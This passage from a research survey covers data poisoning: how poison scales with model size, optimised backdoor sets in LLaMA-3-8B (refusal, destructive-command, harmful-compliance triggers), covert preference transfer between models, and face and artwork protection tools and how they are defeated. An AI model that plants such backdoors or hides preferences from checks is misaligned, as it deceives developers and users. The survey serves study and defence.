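In this example, poison harms the large model more than the small one when it makes up more than about 3% of the text, and less below that. This dependence on the poison rate is another reason why studies can reach different conclusions about the effect of model size.

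With the same invented constants, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would raise the large model's perplexity on clean text by about 0.0003%. The law may not hold at such low poisoning rates, since Halder and colleagues used much more poison. But the example shows how a backdoor could work reliably in a model that seems undamaged in ordinary tests.

The exponent also changes during training. It starts near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then falls in the smaller ones, making dilution less effective, and rises in the larger ones. The trend with size may partly reflect training time, because the largest model's listed training budget is about twice what the researchers' formula gives.

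### Why the exponent is unexpected

A simple argument predicts that a is 2. Without poison, training moves the weights towards a point that minimises the loss on clean text. A little poison shifts the point they move towards by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean text is nearly flat around its minimum, so it rises with the square of the shift, and half as much poison should do a quarter of the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that a is generally 2 if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction from the minimum.

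Their measured exponents are not whole numbers, so at least one of these conditions must fail. They suggest that the valley is almost level in many directions, which a model learns only slowly. As training time T increases, the clean signal that the model has yet to learn shrinks as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. When the two effects are in balance, the exponent is

a = 2β / (β + γ).

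For example, β = 2 and γ = 1 give an exponent of 4/3. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the assumptions linking this theory to real language models.

Dilution can fail in a simpler model that can be solved exactly. The learner in this model has to estimate many separate quantities, and each training example is about only one of them. If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, they limit the effect of poison on every estimate. In one version of the model, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by the same factor. If each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate the estimate it affects. The same cut then makes poisoned estimates rarer but no less wrong, and the total damage falls only by a factor of 10.

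A backdoor trigger resembles an extreme version of the second case, because clean text contains almost no examples of it. The comparison is loose, since the model measures damage on ordinary inputs, but it suggests why 260 billion clean tokens could leave a backdoor intact. Dilution depends on how much of the clean data is relevant to what the poison targets, and most of a larger training set may be irrelevant to a rare phrase.

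### Poison chosen on one model and used on another

Any model that trains on poisoned data can learn the behaviour the data demonstrates, so attackers don't have to fit the poison to a surrogate model the way they fit an adversarial image. They can still choose the poisoned examples that work best on a particular model, but that advantage may not carry over to other models.

The choice of poisoned examples can greatly affect how well an attack works. Muhamed and colleagues studied three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, which made it refuse harmless requests, reply with a destructive computer command or agree to harmful requests. With the number of poisoned examples and everything else fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% across different sets of examples. They trained a small language model to predict how well a set would work from its text, used it to rank hundreds of thousands of possible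 sets, and tested only the most promising.

| Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 9 | 20% | 80% |
| Replies with a destructive command | 9 | 29% | 69% |
| Agrees to harmful requests | 5 | 34% | 58% |

The effect of a set depended partly on how its examples combined. In a smaller version of the refusal test, a set of four reached 76%, but four copies of the best single example had no effect. Most studies use random poison, so they may badly underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

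To test whether the advantage transfers, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models on each of ten chosen sets and ten random ones. Five of the models were other versions of LLaMA, and the rest were Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and Yi 1.5 9B. For each model and backdoor, they compared the best chosen set with the best random one by the probability the model assigned to the attacker's intended answer.

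The evidence that careful selection carries over to other models is weak. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models for refusals, six for harmful requests and four for the destructive command. That is 16 of 27 comparisons, and 27 coin tosses give at least 16 heads about one time in five. Many of the differences were also small, and the clearest gain for refusals was on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model the researchers used to choose the sets.

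This should not reassure developers much, because a random set can also work very well on a new model. After training on the best random set, Mistral 7B gave the tokens of the destructive command an average probability of more than 99%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train loses some efficiency but can still succeed.

### Preferences that pass from teacher to student

Developers often train one model on text written by another, so poison can also spread between models. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a student model developed a preference for owls after training on strings of numbers from a teacher model that had one.

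According to Draganov and colleagues, this worked only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. When Qwen learned from data written by GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. One explanation is that two models with the same starting weights link numbers and owls in the same accidental way, which an unrelated model is unlikely to share. If so, developers could avoid the problem by not training a model on the output of another model with the same base.

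*Phantom Transfer* suggests this precaution isn't enough. Its teachers wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers, and students from other model families still picked up the preference. The table shows how often three students named the target after training on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3 12B. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the preference never named the target.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
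|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Gemma 4, the student most closely related to the teacher, picked up the preference for Reagan the least, which is further evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the models being related. However, every answer in these training sets was poisoned. The attack's effect depends on the share of poisoned answers, so a developer who mixed in mostly clean data would probably see less of it.

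Ordinary answers may contain hints that any broadly trained model can learn from. The teacher model that favoured the United Kingdom sometimes used British phrases, such as "bin liners", in its answers. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the attack still worked after another model had rephrased every answer. It also worked after a model with a full description of the attack had filtered the answers. Checks on the trained student model sometimes revealed the tampering, but they worked less well when Draganov and colleagues made the preference depend on a password.

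The preference also passed from Gemma 3 12B to GPT-4.1, so the attacker's teacher can be a small open model even when the target is a large commercial one. GPT-4.1 was not always a better teacher, as it failed to produce an effective set of answers in favour of Stalin. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently well-aligned model may refuse such a role. An attacker might do better with a model that has weaker safety training.

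## Does protective poisoning of photographs and artwork hold against later models?

People also poison training data to protect themselves. Companies collect photographs from the web to build face-recognition systems, and Clearview AI had gathered more than three billion by 2020. Developers of image generators collect artists' work in the same way. Several research groups have responded with free tools that slightly alter a picture before its owner posts it, so that a model trained on it learns something false.

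A company can keep a posted picture for years, so the protective alteration has to work on models that don't exist yet. If attacks built on older, narrower models fail against later ones, poisoning tools will eventually stop protecting the people who used them.

### Hiding a face

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool that alters a user's photographs to move their embeddings towards those of a different person. A recognition system trained on the altered photographs associates the user's name with the wrong features. When a street camera later takes an ordinary photograph of the user, the system matches it more closely to someone else.

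The user doesn't know which model a company will train, so Fawkes computes the changes to the photographs on a surrogate model. Shan and colleagues built four surrogates from two public collections of faces. Without adversarial training of the surrogates, the changes fooled Microsoft's recognition service every time and Amazon's 34% of the time, but never fooled Face++. With adversarial training, they fooled all three services every time and the researchers' own test models at least 95% of the time. However, the tests on commercial services used photographs of only one person, a member of the research team.

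Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) designed *LowKey* to alter a photograph so that its embedding moves away from its original position in four face-recognition models at once. The models combine two network designs with two training methods. They compared LowKey with Fawkes on a collection of celebrity photographs, in which 100 of the 530 celebrities used a protection tool. The table shows how often commercial services recognised these people in new, unaltered photographs.

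| Service and test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The 50 closest matches matter because police often want a list of suspects instead of a single name. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection from Amazon's service, so its perfect score on one researcher's photographs was a poor guide to its effectiveness.

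### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that no tool of this kind can work for long, however well it transfers today. The user must alter a picture before posting it and can't change the copy a company takes, but the company can keep changing its model. Faces change slowly enough that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. The alteration must fool every model that anyone builds in the meantime, because the company needs only one that resists it.

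Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a better tool protects only new pictures, in reply to Shan and colleagues, who had expected their methods to improve along with recognition systems. A company that finds a way past the tools of 2021 can train on pictures from 2021 and ignore everything posted later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with users who altered half their pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with its update. The update alone caused a 100% error rate on the model it was built for, but the mixture caused an error rate of 6%.

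The company can get past the protection by waiting for a model that happens to resist it, which requires no knowledge of the tool. It can also train one to resist it, because the tools are public and the company can use them to alter as many photos of faces as it likes and train on the results. The user usually can't test the company's model, so they have no way to know whether the protection still works.

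### Waiting for a better model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 tests, a different person altered all of their training pictures, and the researchers measured how often each model failed to recognise that person in unaltered pictures. The newest models were MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021, and a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

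| Tool and release date | Face models from 2018 or earlier | MagFace | Adapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, July 2020 | worked only on its own surrogate | failed | failed |
| LowKey, January 2021 | worked | worked | mostly failed |
| Fawkes update, April 2021 | worked | failed | failed |

The release dates only partly support the claim that waiting for newer models defeated these tools. The first version of Fawkes also failed on older models, so it had never transferred well. The updated Fawkes failed against MagFace and CLIP, which were both public before the update. LowKey is the clearest case of a later model defeating a tool, since it worked on every conventional face model and mostly failed only on the adapted CLIP, which the researchers built after LowKey's release.

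The original CLIP, a general-purpose model not designed for face recognition, recognised 83% of unaltered faces and had an error rate of 29% on people protected by LowKey. Further training on two large collections of faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then averaged the weights of the two versions, which gave 92% accuracy on unaltered faces. LowKey doubled the averaged model's error rate from 8% to 16%, but that is little protection for someone who wants to stay hidden.

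Training CLIP to specialise in faces made it more vulnerable to LowKey without changing its design, which suggests that its broad training had protected it. The specialised training probably taught CLIP some of the same features that LowKey's surrogates use. This supports the claim that attacks built on narrow models transfer poorly to broader ones, although the evidence covers only one model and one tool.

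To cover a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers. They used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to build adversarial examples on four networks available in 2015, then tried the same pictures on networks introduced later.

| Network | Introduced | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
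| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | March 2019 | 79% | 29% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The attack still lowered the newest network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so the researchers overstate the result when they call it nearly ineffective against later models. Its effect also didn't decline steadily over time. The 2018 network, one of those Facebook trained on Instagram pictures, resisted the attack better than the networks from 2019 and early 2020 in the table. Two other networks from 2019 had the same design, size and accuracy on unaltered pictures but were trained differently, and their accuracy under attack was 26% and 44%. Resistance therefore depended a good deal on how a network was trained, as well as when.

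Newer attacks transfer much better than plain PGD, but they can't help someone who posted a picture in 2015.

### Training against the tool

Training a model against the tools worked even better than waiting for a newer model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues started with an older face model that had an error rate of 8% on unprotected people and 55% to 77% on people who used one of the tools. They trained it further on altered and unaltered pictures of half the celebrities. Its error rate on other people who used the tools was then no higher than on the average person.

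This is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the company has to resist only the alterations already in its files.

A company can also get this protection without losing accuracy by using its most accurate model first and the more robust one only when the first finds no confident match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that this combination was at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as MagFace alone.

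The company's task is probably harder in practice than in the experiments, which used carefully selected photographs and had only one person at a time using a tool. But few people can alter every picture of themselves. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's pictures were unaltered. A company can also use pictures that people posted before any of these tools existed.

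### Protecting an artist's work

An image generator can learn to imitate a living artist from about 20 pictures. The University of Chicago group that made Fawkes designed a tool to prevent this, described in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Glaze makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, then slightly alters the original so that its embedding resembles the copy's. Both pictures show the same subject, so the alteration mainly affects how a model represents the style.

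Glaze used the image generator Stable Diffusion's encoder as its surrogate. Artists judged the protection successful 93% of the time when the imitator used the same encoder. The rate stayed above 90% with different encoders and was about 92% against a commercial service whose model the researchers didn't know.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool meant to discourage companies from using pictures without permission. Glaze protects one artist's style, whereas Nightshade damages the generator for everyone who uses it. For example, it might alter photographs of dogs so that their embeddings resemble those of cats. A generator trained on enough of these photographs draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

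Nightshade computes its alterations on an open image generator. In most tests, that generator was an unpoisoned version of the model under attack, but Shan and colleagues report that alterations computed on one generator also worked well against others. About 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, even though it had been trained on more than 600 million pictures.

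However, the 100 pictures were part of a 100,000-picture update, not the original training set. In a smaller generator that the researchers trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of related things as that number grew. More pictures of dogs therefore dilute the poison, though more pictures of something unrelated, such as ships, presumably don't. The older generators in the study had been trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept. If the 2% figure also held for them, poisoning their original training would have taken nearly 20,000 altered pictures per concept.

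### Whether imitators can get past the protection

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then used both to generate images of the same ten subjects. Five people compared each pair of images for quality and for likeness to the artist's style.

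People would choose the picture from the model trained on protected art 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With Glaze, they chose it 30% of the time, even when Hönig and colleagues didn't try to get around the protection. Hönig and colleagues used a standard training program whose settings differed slightly from those in Glaze's own tests, which had implied a figure of at most 10%.

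They then tried four ways to get around the protection, mostly with ordinary image-processing tools. The best one gave a median above 40% for all three protection tools, and worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). Choosing the best of the four results for each picture removed the remaining disadvantage, but this comparison favours the imitator, who gets four attempts instead of one.

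Hönig and colleagues used online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in the tools. Artists might notice differences that other people miss, although their customers might miss them too. Protection also varied a good deal between artists, and an artist cannot check how well it works for them.

The protection failed because imitators adapted, not because models became more robust. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was the model Glaze's makers had used in their tests, and the most successful methods relied on techniques available before the protection tools came out. In the case of the training program, the imitator didn't even need to adapt on purpose.

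*LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), is a clearer case of deliberate adaptation, since they built it to detect and remove such alterations. It identified pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. Detection alone need not hurt artists, because a company that discards every picture it identifies keeps them out of its training set, as the artists wanted. The harm comes when a company removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway. The researchers share their code only on request and for research.

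General progress in image models can also help an imitator. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary models that turn one picture into another can defeat protections of this kind, and predicts that the threat will grow as these models improve. The model the imitator trains could still be as vulnerable to protective alterations as before, because another model has already removed them from the pictures.

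### What the toolmakers still claim

Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, responded to the argument about face recognition by pointing to a difference between recognition systems and image generators. A recognition system gives one name or another, so weakening an alteration may be enough to restore the right answer. But an image generator's output can change by degrees, so even a weakened alteration can spoil the imitation. When they trained a generator to resist Glaze, artists still judged the protection successful more than 88% of the time, largely because this training made the pictures worse.

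The results of Hönig and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect can be small. A median in the low forties means that a trace of the protection survives, but an imitator could probably tolerate it. After Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their findings, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, designed to resist these methods. That version can't protect copies of pictures that artists had already posted with an earlier one.

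This is consistent with the papers on Fawkes and Glaze, which both acknowledge that a future method might defeat the tools and expose pictures people had already altered. Shan and colleagues present Glaze as a way to give artists some protection until laws catch up, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also think the solution has to come from legislation.

They disagree more about whether temporary protection does more good than harm, which depends on what people would do without it. An artist who must post work to find customers loses little more than some image quality by altering it first. Someone who would otherwise have kept their photographs private may post them because they trust the tool, and will be worse off when it fails.

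### An attacker who can try again

Someone who attacks a finished model has the advantage of acting second, which the company has in these cases. Once the developer has committed to a model by releasing it, the attacker can study it, see which attempts fail and change the attack, often without anyone noticing. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, whereas the protection on a photograph has to keep working against every new model.

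Suppose an altered photograph has a 90% chance of fooling each new recognition model, and the results are independent. The chance that it fools all of the next 20 models is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the protection will probably fail against at least one of them. An attacker trying to defeat a chatbot, by contrast, needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

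People who plant backdoors in language models also have to choose their poison before training, but they can keep the trigger secret, test each released model and publish new poison before the next one is trained. They don't need the attack to work on every company's model.

A model that resists an old alteration may still fail against a new one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that someone could design a new tool to defeat CLIP along with all the other models they tested.
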